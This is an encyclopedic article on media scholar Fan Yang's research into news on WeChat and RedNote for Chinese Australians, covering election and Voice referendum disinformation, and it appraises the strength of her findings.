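# Fan Yang: career and research at the University of Melbourne and the ADM+S Centre

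## Education and doctoral research on WeChat news in Australia

Fan Yang is a media scholar at the University of Melbourne who studies Chinese-language social media in Australia, the political disinformation that reaches migrants through it, and the human labour behind artificial intelligence. She is a postdoctoral research fellow at Melbourne Law School and at the university's node of the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S). Her ADM+S staff profile, *Dr Fan Yang*, lists interests including digital ethics, migration politics and "postcolonial technoscience", roughly the study of how colonial history still shapes science and technology. A different Fan Yang teaches at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and wrote *Faked in China*.

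The Australian Research Council, which distributes federal money for university research, funds ADM+S. Automated decision-making is the use of software, including AI, to make or shape decisions that people would otherwise make, such as which posts a user sees. The centre opened in 2020 and has funding until 2027, according to *ARC Automated Decision Making + Society*, a web page from UNSW, one of the centre's eight member universities. Its researchers come from law, media studies, the social sciences and computer science. It has 230 members and 20 partner organisations, including Telstra, Google Australia and the public broadcaster, the ABC, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Yang sits on the Executive Committee, which oversees the centre's strategy, budgets, staffing and research projects.

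The University of Melbourne's staff page, *Dr Fan Yang*, lists two bachelor's degrees from Xiamen University in China, a master's from the University of Melbourne and a PhD from Deakin University, also in Victoria. She wrote her doctorate in Deakin's School of Communication and Creative Arts and was still a candidate in October 2021, by which time she was publishing steadily. An early biography, the Lowy Institute's *Fan Yang*, mentions work on the history of Chinese ethnic media in Australia, China's cybersecurity legislation and surveillance technologies, as well as her thesis subject, news on WeChat.

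### How WeChat carries news

WeChat is a Chinese app for messaging, paying bills, shopping and reading. Tencent developed it in Shenzhen in 2010, and by 2020 it reportedly had more than 1.2 billion monthly active users. Yang's early research concerns its Official Accounts feature, which has let businesses and media outlets publish articles to subscribers since August 2012. The articles arrive in a separate folder from friends' posts. WeChat's short-video feature, Channels, instead recommends videos to people who have never subscribed to the account that posted them.

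*The 2019 Australian federal election on WeChat Official Accounts* (Yang and Martin, 2020) cites a 2018 survey of 522 Chinese migrants in Australia, in which 60.3 per cent named WeChat Official Accounts as their primary source of news and information. Language is one reason. Yang and Martin suggest another is that young people who have recently left China find the Australian media's picture of China jarringly different from the one they grew up with.

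Yang, Fordyce and Heemsbergen (2024), in *Toward a Translational News Ecology*, describe the rules for the accounts. Every account must be linked to a business registered in China, and a few Australian politicians have paid firms run by Chinese nationals to register accounts for them. An account without special government approval can send out no more than eight articles a day, in a single bulletin. The publisher uploads the bulletin in advance, and WeChat releases it to subscribers only after automated censorship. Human censors may still intervene later, as Sun and Yu explain in a commentary for the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2023). According to an earlier analysis from the same university, UTS (2021), most accounts may not report original news, because only media organisations recognised by the Chinese authorities have that right. These accounts may quote or repost authorised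 sources, and WeChat's administrators can delete their articles or, in serious cases, close the accounts.

Official Accounts make their money from advertising. WeChat has withdrawn its own programmatic and targeted advertising from Australia, where it now earns only commissions on payments, so almost all the advertisements readers see come from the accounts themselves. Each account finds its own business partners and builds their advertisements into its articles. Newspapers on Facebook typically post links to bring readers to their own websites, but most Official Accounts have little or no presence outside WeChat, and their income depends on how many people open their articles there. Their editors and journalists work for the accounts and are not employed by Tencent.

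### The thesis and the "little editors"

Yang's thesis, *News Manufactories on WeChat: The Word Business, Censorship and Pseudo-Journalism*, examines how these small publishers work on the inside. Australian commentators had argued for years about whether WeChat carried Beijing's influence into the country, mostly without knowing who wrote the articles or why. Yang interviewed the production teams and observed them at work, paying particular attention to how they made decisions and managed themselves, according to her Policy Forum biography, *Fan Yang*. Another biography from her doctoral years, *Fan Yang* in Pearls and Irritations, gives the thesis's theoretical lens as "Human-Computer Mediation". This means that an editor's choices and the software's constraints affect each other, so a study of only one would miss much of what happens.

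A reader's phone shows only the end of that process, which makes the rest hard to study. Yang, Heemsbergen and Marshall (2022) propose two ways around this in *Studying WeChat Official Accounts with novel 'backend-in' and 'traceback' methods*. The "backend-in" method starts with the part of the platform that the account's operators use and works forward to what the subscriber sees. This places the research at a level between the political economy of a large technology company and the small gestures of a person using an app. In the "traceback" method, researcher and informant together reconstruct how WeChat's functions have changed over time, and how those changes altered working habits, the organisation of the business and the incentives to publish one thing over another. This method relies on memory, and an editor whose account suffered under a rule change may have a biased memory of it.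 But outsiders have few other ways to learn the history of a platform whose backend is closed to the public.

Yang's published work describes how an article is produced. An editor picks a story from the Australian press that will matter to the account's readers. In the 2019 election sample, these were largely stories about immigration and education policy, property, relations with China, and politicians of Chinese background. Yang and Martin connect this selection with the middle-class character of recent skilled migration. The editor then translates the story freely. Drawing on her earlier empirical work, Yang and colleagues describe a process of "editorialization and denationalization", in which the editor adds a slant and rebuilds the story around readers' ethnic, cultural and emotional ties, with less concern for faithful translation than journalism would normally demand. The editor also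 adds a headline, often an alarming one. After the 2019 election, one account told its readers that tens of thousands of Australians were preparing to flee the country. Finally, the editor removes or softens anything that might offend Beijing, inserts the advertisement, and submits the bulletin for WeChat's automated check.

Translation is cheap, and it lets accounts without reporting rights carry news. "Word business", a term from the thesis's subtitle, fits a trade that buys cheap translation and sells the resulting attention to advertisers. The subtitle's other term, "pseudo-journalism", fits articles that look like news but don't follow its rules. Yang and colleagues later wrote that most accounts routinely publish articles that breach Australian journalistic standards, but that many take pride in their integrity and try to do real investigative reporting.

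In July 2023 Yang returned to the people who produce WeChat posts. Her article *Affective News, Affective Labor* (Yang, 2023), in the journal *Social Media + Society*, is about the Chinese women in Australia who work as "little editors" of Official Accounts. "Little editor" translates *xiaobian*, a common Chinese word for people who write and edit posts online. "Affective news" is Yang's term for sensational content, and "affective labour" is a term from social theory for work that consists in producing or managing feelings. She opens by asking who or what is responsible for such content. The word "what" allows the platform and its business model to be among the causes, whereas a critic of a lurid headline would usually blame only the person who wrote it.

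### The 2019 federal election

Yang's study with Fran Martin, a Melbourne colleague, appeared in *Melbourne Asia Review* in December 2020, during Yang's doctorate. They searched WeChat in Mandarin for terms such as "Australian federal election", "Liberal Party" and "Labor Party", and collected 318 articles by hand from February to May 2019. News accounts produced much of this material, but businesses, Christian groups and politicians also had accounts that covered the campaign.

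The articles overwhelmingly favoured the Liberal Party, the senior partner in the conservative coalition then in government under Scott Morrison. Some of this content was paid for, although WeChat's stated policy rules out political advertising. Two of the most popular accounts, Australian Red Scarf and Melbourne WeLife, ran Liberal Party advertisements, and smaller accounts then passed them on. A note at the end saying that the party had provided the material distinguished the advertisements from translated news. Yang and Martin warn against inferring that all these accounts were formally aligned with the party. Most were primarily commercial, and a connection with a major party might make an account look credible to readers and therefore to advertisers.

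WeChat accounts also published falsehoods alongside partisan content. In 2017 an account called Ziyou Xi'ao claimed that Safe Schools, an anti-bullying programme endorsed by Labor, would teach pupils how to have homosexual intercourse. The story circulated in WeChat groups again before the 2019 vote. Another article presented Labor's asylum policy in racist and Islamophobic terms. Deleting it from the accounts that had published it did little to stop it from spreading, because people kept sharing screenshots in group chats. Yang and Martin identify a tactic in which an account publishes something false, collects the clicks, and deletes the article before anyone can report it to the platform's administrators in China, who might suspend the account.

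Yang and Martin report that the influential local WeChat accounts tended to contradict accounts with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. For example, Tiexue Junshi, a military-affairs account in China, mocked Morrison while the Australian accounts were promoting his side. Much of the Australian press had worried during the campaign that Beijing would use WeChat to sway voters, but Yang and Martin did not find the party in control.

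The evidence is better on the first point than on the second. A search for election terms will turn up electioneering, and the article does not report how many of the 318 pieces favoured each party, though "overwhelmingly" leaves little doubt about the direction. The absence of an open party line in public articles does not rule out quieter pressure from Beijing, and Yang and Martin say only that the party did not show "complete or direct" control at that time. They also could not trace every false story to its origin, and they concede that the wildest headlines may not be typical of Chinese-language media as a whole.

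### Translating Tension

Yang's 2021 paper for the Lowy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank in Sydney, is about a less overt kind of pressure. *Translating Tension* examines 501 articles on Australia–China relations that three daily Chinese-language outlets published between April and December 2020, and adds interviews with senior people in the industry. The articles concern the trade dispute between the two countries and the quarrel that began when Zhao Lijian, a spokesperson for the Chinese Foreign Ministry, tweeted a doctored image of an Australian soldier holding a knife to an Afghan child's throat, and Morrison called for an apology.

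Only 11 of the 501 articles, or 2.2 per cent, appeared to be original. The outlets had translated or reworked the rest from mainstream media, largely Australian titles such as the *Australian Financial Review*, the *Daily Mail* and *The Sydney Morning Herald*. Yang sorted the articles by their implied sympathies, using labels she calls "broad and imprecise". A "Canberra-leaning" article portrayed Australia's conduct as reasonable and criticised China, a "Beijing-leaning" one did the opposite, and a "neutral" one criticised neither government.

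| Outlet | Founded | Owner from | Estimated circulation | Canberra-leaning articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Chinese Daily | 1987 | Hong Kong | 17,000 to 20,000 | almost 80% |
| Daily Chinese Herald | 1990 | Taiwan | 20,000 | 66% |
| Media Today | 2010 | mainland China | 600,000 | 70% |

Between 12 and 30 per cent of articles leaned towards Beijing, depending on the outlet. Of the 24 articles about the Afghan tweet, 20 leaned towards Canberra. The outlet with a mainland Chinese owner was no more favourable to Beijing overall than the one with a Taiwanese owner, which is evidence against judging these outlets by their owners' politics.

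The totals do not capture changes in wording, however. When 9 News reported that Morrison had "demanded" an apology, Australian Chinese Daily wrote that he had "advised" the Chinese government to apologise. The next day the same paper edited a report from SBS, Australia's multicultural public broadcaster, to present Zhao's tweet as "reasonable" and Australia's response as an overreaction. The first of these articles still counted as Canberra-leaning. Because nearly everything in the sample came from other newsrooms, the scores partly measure the slant of the Australian press. The editors' own contribution is clearer in their small changes to the wording.

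The interviewees gave reasons for the softening that had little to do with loyalty. Recent migrants found the Australian tone hostile, and the outlets wanted to keep them as readers. Media professionals also feared that Beijing might punish their employees, their families or the company's revenue. That fear is easy to understand, since some of the translators were in mainland China, according to *Chinese language news outlets in Australia 'self-censor' to avoid repercussions*, a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. But when China offered overseas outlets ready-made content under its "Go Out" campaign, one interviewee recalled, "The market didn't like it." Sun and Yu, at UTS, later described similar pressures on Official Accounts. Editors avoid criticism of China to survive, and they are equally nervous about covering Australia–China politics because someone in Australia may call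 them instruments of the Communist Party.

Yang recommended that Australia better regulate Chinese-language media and support independent work in it. She discussed the paper on the institute's podcast in October 2021 with Fergus Ryan, an analyst of Chinese technology and media at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute.

The outlets in both studies faced the same incentives, although they appear reckless in one and timid in the other. A false story about the Labor Party brought clicks and carried little risk if an editor deleted it in time, whereas a blunt sentence about Beijing could cost the outlet its revenue or bring trouble to a translator's family.

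## Appointment at Melbourne and the study of the 2023 Voice referendum

Yang moved to the University of Melbourne in 2023, probably between March and October. Her East Asia Forum article *Is WeChat's Threat To Australian Elections Overstated?* mentions the campaign for the New South Wales election of March 2023, and its author note still lists her as a postdoctoral research associate at Deakin and RMIT. On 11 October 2023, the radio programme *The Wire* broadcast David Zhuang's *Why some Chinese-Australians are voting 'No'*, which introduces her as a research fellow at Melbourne Law School and ADM+S. Author notes are often out of date, so she may have started somewhat earlier than these items suggest.

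Her university staff page also lists publications on subjects other than WeChat. A 2024 article is about how local governments have responded to 5G "small cells", the low-powered antennas that phone companies fix to poles and buildings. A book chapter from the same year reflects on the scroll-back method, in which a researcher and a participant go back through the participant's old social media posts and discuss them. It resembles the traceback method she used with WeChat editors, but uses the old posts to prompt the participant's memory. In 2025 she published on Indonesian–Australian media during the "infodemic", the flood of true and false information that came with Covid-19. The title presents translation as a form of "care" that builds trust, a more positive view of translation than the one in her WeChat research. Another 2025 article is about "invisible activism" by queer people in China.

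### The translational news ecology

Yang has done much of her work on WeChat with Robbie Fordyce of Monash University and Luke Heemsbergen of Deakin. In their 2024 paper *Toward a Translational News Ecology*, Yang and colleagues analysed 3,462 articles that 135 Official Accounts published between May 2021 and May 2022, the year before the federal election. Only 28 of the articles contained nothing translated from other Australian news media. The rest typically combined several reports or public announcements, and the accounts labelled the result "original" to get around WeChat's rules on plagiarism.

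The team calls a news system that relies on this kind of reworking a "translational news ecology". The "little editors" choose which stories from the English-language press reach readers who may have few other sources, so their choices change the picture of politics those readers get. The economy, immigration, Covid-19 and relations with China were prominent in the 2022 sample, but gender equity and climate change were not. Climate change appeared mostly in reports of extreme weather or in advertorials for solar panels.

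Yang and colleagues also use the word "translational" to make a theoretical claim. Scholars of colonialism have often treated translation as an opportunity for a less powerful group to answer back, but the team found very little of this on WeChat. The accounts depended on dominant media for their material and made money from it. Since 2019 the team has repeatedly found the accounts passing on conservative arguments against immigration, especially humanitarian immigration, even though their producers and target readers are migrants. Some readers, however, complained in the comments about misleading reports and brash endorsements, and understood that clicks brought in advertising revenue.

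Political advertising was equally unsystematic. The team found 133 articles with advertisements for particular candidates, despite WeChat's policy against such advertisements. AFNDaily, a Sydney account for Chinese business elites, took advertisements from Liberal, Labor and independent candidates. One post contained both a pro-Albanese and an anti-Albanese advertisement.

The team saw no coordinated attempt by Chinese state bodies to help either side. Of the accounts in the sample, 29 per cent were based in China, but they posted about the election only occasionally, and the Chinese embassy's account did not cover it. A company in Fujian had bought Morrison's account after his team stopped using it, a purchase that coalition politicians presented as a cybersecurity breach.

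In her East Asia Forum article, Yang explains that the team looked for China-sponsored articles with a strong preference for one candidate, which had been easy to see in Hong Kong's 2022 Chief Executive election. This test would miss hidden payments or private requests to editors, which limits what the finding can show. There were also signs of Beijing's influence in what the accounts left out. They did not translate politicians' campaign remarks about human rights in Xinjiang and Hong Kong. They also tended to portray the coalition's handling of China as unreasonable.

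### The share-capture tool

For years researchers could download tweets in bulk through Twitter's open interface, which is one reason so much research on Australian elections is about Twitter. WeChat has no comparable interface, so the team developed a method called share-capture, which combines daily reading by a person with a little automation.

A researcher who reads Chinese uses a single research account to subscribe to the chosen accounts. Each morning the researcher looks through the headlines and reads the relevant articles in full. The researcher then shares each article from WeChat to a group chat on Telegram, another messaging app, and adds hashtags for its themes. Readers' comments go into the chat too, without names. A Telegram bot, a small program that acts on messages in the chat, then scrapes the article's text from its web address and stores everything in a database. Fordyce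 published an early version of the software as *Yet Another Computational HASS Tool for the Mobile Investigation of Platforms* (2023), where "HASS" stands for humanities and social sciences. According to its description, the automation is mild and the tool has no crawlers to gather posts by itself.

Daily reading lets the team record articles before they disappear from the platform. During the referendum campaign, the Australian Electoral Commission (AEC), which runs national votes, paid for 13 explanatory articles on major accounts. These later came down, largely because of the contracts with the accounts, according to the team's contribution to Cinque, Jones and colleagues (2024), *Industries of infrastructural futures, automated cultures, and algorithmic dynamics*. A search a year later would have missed them. However, the database depends heavily on the judgement of whoever is reading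 that morning, and an article with an uninformative headline may never enter it. For the 2022 election study, other team members checked a selection of the codes, and those who could not read Chinese relied on browser translation.

### The Voice referendum

On 14 October 2023 Australians voted on whether to write an Indigenous Voice to Parliament into the constitution. The Voice would have been a body of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people that could advise Parliament and the government on matters affecting them, with no power to make or block laws. The change needed a majority of voters nationally and a majority in at least four of the six states, and it got neither. Nationally, 39.9 per cent voted Yes, although early polling had put support at about 65 per cent.

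Yang published early findings a week before the vote in *No campaign is dominating the Voice debate among Chinese Australians on WeChat* (2023), an article in The Conversation. Between February and September, her team found just over 110 posts, two short videos and 339 comments. About 98.5 per cent of the comments leaned towards No. But a No video posted by the account YamiChew at the end of September drew more than 300 comments in a day, while a Labor video explaining the Voice drew none. The 98.5 per cent figure may therefore describe the audience of a single video.

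The full study, *Contextualizing critical disinformation during the 2023 Voice referendum on WeChat* (Yang, Heemsbergen and Fordyce, 2025), came out two years later in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. It extended a report that Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy, had funded in 2023. A bilingual researcher checked 135 Australia-based accounts every day and used share-capture to collect 262 articles. The team also collected 20 short videos from Channels, which the researcher had to save by hand because they had no web addresses for the bot to scrape. The dataset also includes 2,715 comments and covers January to December 2023.

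Of the 262 articles, 52 openly supported No, and most of the others endorsed neither side but used sensational language. One headline announced as breaking news that Australia was about to hold an immediate, compulsory referendum, "after 24 years", and would soon change significantly. It made an ordinary vote sound like an emergency and didn't tell readers what the vote was about. Sixty-five of the articles were campaign advertisements, 11 of them for Yes. The team reported in Cinque and colleagues that nine accounts produced about half of the coverage.

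The videos attracted far more discussion. Yang and colleagues sorted the comments on both formats by the side they favoured:

| Format | Items | Comments for No | Comments for Yes | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official Account articles | 262 | 76 | 10 | 47 |
| Channels videos | 20 | 2,368 | 157 | 56 |

On the videos, 91.7 per cent of comments favoured No. The article figures are harder to interpret. The team reports that 129 articles had no comments, which leaves 133 comments across the other 133 articles. Each of these articles may have had one comment, or the team may have coded only one comment, or one overall verdict, per article.

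The 76 article comments favouring a No vote were often about something other than the Voice. Twenty-four attacked the Labor government, another 24 expressed fear that the change would disadvantage Chinese Australians, and eleven predicted higher taxes. Nine praised British colonisation, including one that said Australia would have remained a pre-modern society without mostly British immigrants. Five commenters thought the matter had nothing to do with them. One said they were neither a "robber" nor an immigrant brought by robbers, and asked why they should answer for other people's mistakes.

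Videos on the No side averaged 979 likes and 4,447 shares, compared with 110 likes and 359 shares for those on the Yes side. Yang and colleagues describe the gap as "orders of magnitude", but the likes differ about ninefold and the shares about twelvefold, which is roughly one order of magnitude. One explanation they offer is that Yes videos often featured politicians and other prominent people speaking English, which many in the audience could not easily follow.

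### The YamiChew video

The team closely analysed one video from the account YamiChew. The account's owner had mainly posted videos of a family dog before turning to the referendum, and Yang and colleagues report that the owner was a Liberal Party member and campaign volunteer. In the video, dated 27 September 2023, the owner stands on a park path wearing a "Vote No" badge and calmly sets out a case. Users reposted it more than 10,000 times within 24 hours.

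The speaker begins with the AEC's official booklet, which printed eight reasons to vote Yes and ten to vote No, and treats the two extra reasons as a point for No. The speaker's main argument, a constitutional one, is that the Voice would be an unprecedented "fourth" power because the United States, Britain and France have no equivalent. The speaker then credits Australia's open, multicultural society to the absence of Aboriginal recognition from the law since a referendum in 1967, and warns that recognition would bring back racial privilege and make Chinese migrants a "third nation" below Indigenous and white Australians. The speaker supports this warning with a comparison from Chinese history, suggesting that the privileges of the Manchu elite helped to bring down the Qing dynasty.

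Yang and colleagues respond that the Voice would have been advisory and that AAP FactCheck, a news agency's fact-checking service, had already rejected the "fourth power" claim. They add that the 1967 referendum did not take race out of the constitution, but brought Aboriginal people within the federal Parliament's power to make special laws for particular races. The Qing comparison fails because the Manchus ruled China, whereas Indigenous Australians are a colonised people. The team argues that the video worked by exploiting gaps in its audience's knowledge, since viewers who had grown up in China would know about the Qing dynasty but might know little about Indigenous rights.

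These rebuttals are sound, but two other claims about the video have less support. The team calls it "intentionally misleading" but gives no direct evidence that the speaker disbelieved what they said, and a party member can be sincerely wrong about constitutional law. The team also attributes the video's popularity partly to WeChat's algorithms, which it believes reward emotional content. But it chose this video partly because the delivery was unusually rational, and it could not see how the algorithms ranked content.

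### Comments, votes and persuasion

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the comments did not match the vote, and write that the ethnic Chinese vote "leaned to 'Yes'". They cite Fu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Engagement of Chinese Australians in the 2023 Australian Indigenous Voice Referendum*, an essay by four academics who had campaigned for Yes. Fu and colleagues report that the Yes vote was above the national average in 14 of 15 suburbs with many residents of Chinese ancestry.

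Although the Yes vote was above average, only three of the 15 suburbs voted Yes, according to the election analyst Ben Raue's *The Indian-Australian vote for Yes* in The Tally Room. In most of the others, the Yes vote was between 40 and 50 per cent. Suburb totals also include people of every other background, so they cannot show exactly how Chinese Australians voted. The evidence suggests that Chinese Australians were somewhat more favourable to the Voice than the country as a whole and probably divided, unlike the commenters under the videos, 92 per cent of whom favoured No.

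The gap may arise partly because people who comment on a video have usually chosen to watch it, and because many WeChat users in Australia are not citizens and so cannot vote. Yang and colleagues also suspect that some of the amplification was not "organic", because its volume and tone were outside the usual range for these accounts. If they are right, the comments are an even less reliable measure of opinion.

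The averages for likes and shares are based on 20 videos from eight accounts, and one video may account for much of the difference. Fu and colleagues describe a No video by a Melbourne vlogger that users forwarded 20,400 times and liked 3,900 times. Its arguments match YamiChew's, and it is very likely the same video. The team does not report how many of the 20 videos were for No. If ten were, this one would account for nearly half of the No videos' shares. Medians would have shown how a typical video on each side performed.

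A share also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. People share things they already agree with, and sometimes things they want to mock. In the Lowy Institute's *Chinese Social Media and the 2025 Australian Federal Election* (2024), the team wrote that creators of misleading content had outperformed community truth-tellers "in influencing individual voters". The data support only the narrower claim that misleading videos got more engagement. To measure influence, the researchers would have needed to survey voters before and after they watched, or to run an experiment. Even the engagement claim needs some qualification, because the correction videos found an audience. Fu and colleagues report that one rebuttal of a viral No video had 12,300 views on WeChat, and another had 11,773 on RedNote, the Chinese app for sharing images, videos and advice.

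### Critical disinformation and political opinion

Definitions of disinformation usually depend on whether a message is false, whether its author meant to deceive, and whether it does harm. Yang and colleagues use a different approach, "critical disinformation studies", which the American scholars Rachel Kuo and Alice Marwick proposed in 2021. They argued that researchers should also ask how misleading media sustain existing inequalities of power. For the referendum, Yang's team defines disinformation as media strategies that mix truths and falsehoods to reinforce racial hierarchies and colonial narratives. The team argues that campaigners mobilised one marginal group, Chinese-speaking migrants, to harm another, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people.

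The "third nation" warning shows why the approach is attractive. A fact-checker would struggle to mark a prediction about social standing true or false, but the warning makes one minority afraid of losing out to another. The team goes beyond fact, intent and harm because, it says, these tests leave such material unexamined and regulators then ignore it. For the same reason, the team writes that its approach "is not meant to make a distinction between opinion and information". The team is concerned with power, and opinions as well as false statements can support a racial hierarchy.

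People can understand the Voice and still oppose it, for example because they believe a constitution should never distinguish between citizens by ancestry. Others will reply that equal treatment means little after two centuries of dispossession, but this is a disagreement about political principle, and calling one side disinformation does not settle it. The team's definition of disinformation requires some falsehood, but under its looser coding rule, material counts as disinformation to the extent that it is "situated in structures of power, grievance, and racism". One comment in the team's examples of No sentiment reads, in translation, "The Labor Party has taken power games to the extreme." That is a common complaint about a government, and no fact-check could refute it. The definition is also one-sided, since a false claim in favour of the Voice would not reinforce a racial hierarchy and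 so would not count.

The team hardly needs the wider definition to count the YamiChew video, its best example, as disinformation, because the video's claims about a fourth power and the 1967 referendum are wrong by ordinary standards. The critical approach is more useful for explaining why those errors appealed to this audience than for deciding which posts to count as disinformation.

Haiqing Yu, a media scholar at RMIT and a chief investigator at ADM+S, writes in *The campaign to persuade*, published in Pearls and Irritations, that both camps used the word "misinformation" to silence opponents. One undecided voter sent a Yes campaigner a No post about a racial hierarchy with Asians at the bottom and asked what the campaigner thought of it. The campaigner told him to do his fact-checking. The voter told Yu that this was the pivotal moment in his decision to vote No.

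## Monitoring Chinese-language platforms in the 2025 federal election

By the federal election of 3 May 2025, Yang's team was monitoring both WeChat and RedNote through a project called RECapture. Yang leads the project with Fordyce and Heemsbergen as co-leads, and Dan Dai, Stevie Zhang and Mengjie Cai were research assistants. The Susan McKinnon Foundation funded the work in 2024 and 2025, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Chinese social media platform RedNote a new battleground ahead of federal election* (2025). The team had collected WeChat posts since 2019 and added RedNote in 2024, SBS News reported in *The voters who could see more misinformation this election* (2025). ADM+S describes the WeChat dataset that Yang co-leads as one of the largest of its kind.

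RedNote began as an app for lifestyle posts and shopping, and anyone with a phone number can open an account. Yang told the ABC that political material spreads far more easily there than on WeChat, where much of it stays in closed groups or Official Accounts. Estimates of RedNote's Australian audience differ tenfold. *Chinese social media platform RedNote fuels misinformation concerns in Australian election* (Hui, 2025) gives more than 700,000 monthly users, while SBS's *Voters are being engaged on Chinese social media this election* gives 70,000. The larger figure is more plausible because, according to SBS News' *Misinformation and disinformation appears rife on non-English social media*, about 1.4 million Australians have Chinese ancestry and more than half of them use the app.

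### Misleading posts in the campaign

Between November 2024 and February 2025 the team compiled a dossier of misleading RedNote posts about both major parties and independent candidates. It became a main source for Echo Hui's ABC investigation, published on 20 March. Many of the posts made false claims about opposition leader Peter Dutton's policies on nuclear energy, immigration, housing and health care.

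The ABC separately found more posts, including a deepfake (a video altered with AI) in which Dutton appears to speak Mandarin. The video used a real interview in which Dutton explained why he would not display Indigenous flags beside the Australian flag at press conferences. AI software turned his words into fluent Mandarin in his voice, and the video's maker added the false claim that he had vowed to abolish the Aboriginal flag. The Mandarin lines that SBS quotes in translation are close to what Dutton said in English, so the main falsehood was in the added commentary, which did not require AI.

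The creator later took the video down, but another AI-dubbed Dutton video, about housing, stayed up. RedNote's terms forbid users from making or spreading fake news with AI, and state that people outside China use the service at their own risk. The team had predicted in its March 2024 Lowy Institute article that generative AI would translate audio on demand and produce videos of politicians.

Most of the other examples were real material with misleading captions. A RedNote user presented a 2024 speech by Dutton as a threat to deport Chinese migrants. In the speech, he had told participants in an anti-Israel protest to leave the country if they did not accept the Australian way of life. Other users posted footage of arrests in shopping centres with the false claim that police were rounding up temporary migrants under the Labor government. On WeChat, a post of 25 March used a picture of American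 immigration officers to illustrate a warning that Australia might deport "tens of thousands of Chinese". It had more than 20,000 views, according to 9News' *How the election may be swayed by an app*. Another WeChat rumour was that the election had been cancelled because of Cyclone Alfred.

### The AFN Daily article

The team described its most detailed example in *This election, disinformation is swirling on Chinese social media* (The Conversation, 2025), which Information Age republished. On 4 March AFN Daily, the Sydney outlet that had carried advertisements for all sides in 2022, warned in the furious headline of a WeChat article that Australia was "really going to be in chaos". The headline gave no hint of the subject, so readers had to open the article to find out. They then scrolled past four advertisements, including one for Scott Yung, the Liberal candidate for Bennelong in Sydney.

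AFN Daily's article claimed that the Coalition had overtaken Labor, and illustrated this with part of a poll in which Labor led on welfare, health care and education. The team treats the mismatch as misleading, although a party can lead on those issues and still trail in voting intention. More seriously, the article claimed that Labor had naturalised 12,500 people, mostly of Indian origin, for political advantage. Tony Burke, the immigration minister, had rejected this in February. AFN Daily disputed his denial and compared the growing number of South Asian and Middle Eastern migrants with the number of Chinese migrants. The article received 28,400 clicks in 24 hours.

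WeChat had little reason to intervene. It bans political advertising, but it rarely enforces its rules strictly on content unrelated to Beijing's core interests, according to *Contextualizing critical disinformation during the 2023 Voice referendum on WeChat*. Moderators mostly wait for users to report a post, and readers who agree with an article are unlikely to report it.

The AEC was not monitoring the platform for misleading content, and a complaint would probably have achieved little. The Electoral Act does not require political claims to be true. Section 329 prohibits misleading voters about casting a vote, but the High Court has held that this does not include deciding whom to vote for, as Maley explains in *Managing electoral disinformation*, a chapter in a 2026 book on the election. The section therefore does not cover a false story about Indian migrants, though it might have covered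 the cyclone rumour. The commission could have checked whether Yung's advertisement named the person responsible for it, but that would not have corrected the surrounding article.

### Advertisements and influencers

The team counted 319 Liberal, 68 Labor and 258 independent advertisements on WeChat between October 2024 and April 2025, according to its second Conversation article of the campaign, which Asia Times republished. The BBC reported in *Why Australia's opposition is vying for votes on Chinese social media* that the Coalition was trying to win back Chinese Australian voters it had lost in 2022, on apps it had once talked of banning. A few candidates may account for much of the advertising. Yung and Andy Yin, a former Liberal running as an independent in Bradfield, each published between two and eight advertisements a day in April. At that rate, Yin alone could have placed between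 50 and 200 by the time the team's article appeared.

Campaigns buy advertisements by negotiating with Chinese-language outlets that already have Official Accounts. Prices range from a few hundred to several thousand dollars, and nobody publishes the amounts. The outlet puts the advertisement inside a news article, runs it as sponsored content or distributes it as a video on Channels. Some advertisements include a QR code that takes readers to a private group chat, where outsiders cannot see what the campaign tells people. The team saw one of these codes in sponsored content for Grange Chung, the Liberal candidate for Reid.

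The obstacle on RedNote is shadowbanning, in which a platform hides an account without closing it. More than 20 Australian politicians used the app, but searches for their names often found nothing. Yung and his Labor opponent, Jerome Laxale, were missing from the results. Laxale told The Guardian that other people's posts about him still appeared, so a voter could find an attack on him more easily than his reply.

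Candidates got around this by inviting Chinese Australian influencers to their events and letting them post about the campaign. The candidates also posted pictures of themselves in Chinese restaurants or at Lunar New Year celebrations, and mostly avoided contentious policy. Yang told the ABC that RedNote "actively pushed" political content to likely voters, which is hard to reconcile with her team's finding, reported by SBS, that it rarely recommended such content. Her remark may be about ordinary users' posts and the finding about politicians' accounts.

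Australian law requires an electoral advertisement to name the person or organisation responsible for it. The team found that candidates usually comply on their English-language pages but often do not on WeChat or RedNote. Influencers make the rules harder to apply. Under AEC guidance from April 2025, an influencer's post needs authorisation if the influencer received money or gifts for it, but outsiders cannot tell a paid endorsement from a supporter's post. The team also found unauthorised pages for politicians and candidates that the AEC had not noticed. According to Maley, the commission acted on inadequately authorised signs in eight electorates, including Bennelong, during the same campaign.

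English-language campaigning had similar problems. The Point (2026) reported that an Australian Ad Observatory study found misinformation and "astroturfing" (organised campaigning disguised as grassroots support) were widespread on social media during the election. RECapture studies content for Chinese-speaking audiences, so its figures cannot show whether those audiences saw more false material than other Australians.

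### Commercial motives and foreign interference

The team's central claim is that commercial and domestic political interests drove the disinformation in 2025. Yang told SBS News that the most "problematic and misleading" material appeared to come from migration and education agencies in Australia or overseas. An agency exaggerates the chance that a visa rule will change, attracts worried readers and moves them to a private chat where it can make money from them. 9News described a RedNote video that suggested Burke was keen to cancel visas. The video came with a migration agent's sales pitch and a caption urging viewers to apply for permanent residency before the rules tightened. The ABC traced the post about Dutton deporting Chinese Australians to a mortgage broker based between China and Sydney, who did not answer questions about the motive.

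A sales pitch in a post is good evidence of a commercial motive, but posts without one are harder to explain. Yang has called the commercially driven part of the misleading content "significant" but has not quantified it. The team also wrote "we know they're not political parties" about misleading posts whose origins it was still investigating, but did not explain how it knew. Unauthorised copies of Labor's attack on Dutton's Medicare record did reach RedNote, but anyone could have posted them.

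Others stress the danger from abroad. Senator James Paterson, a Liberal who had chaired an inquiry into foreign interference, told the ABC that authoritarian states are "particularly adept" at using social media to influence politics. In *AI, digital literacy and the future of democracy*, Rogers (2025) cites a warning by ASIO, Australia's domestic intelligence agency, that foreign regimes are targeting diaspora communities with influence campaigns. The Strategist, a publication of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, identified a network of fake accounts that amplified division over the Voice and judged that it was probably part of a Chinese Communist Party campaign. However, those accounts were on American platforms such as Twitter and YouTube, so they provide little evidence about WeChat.

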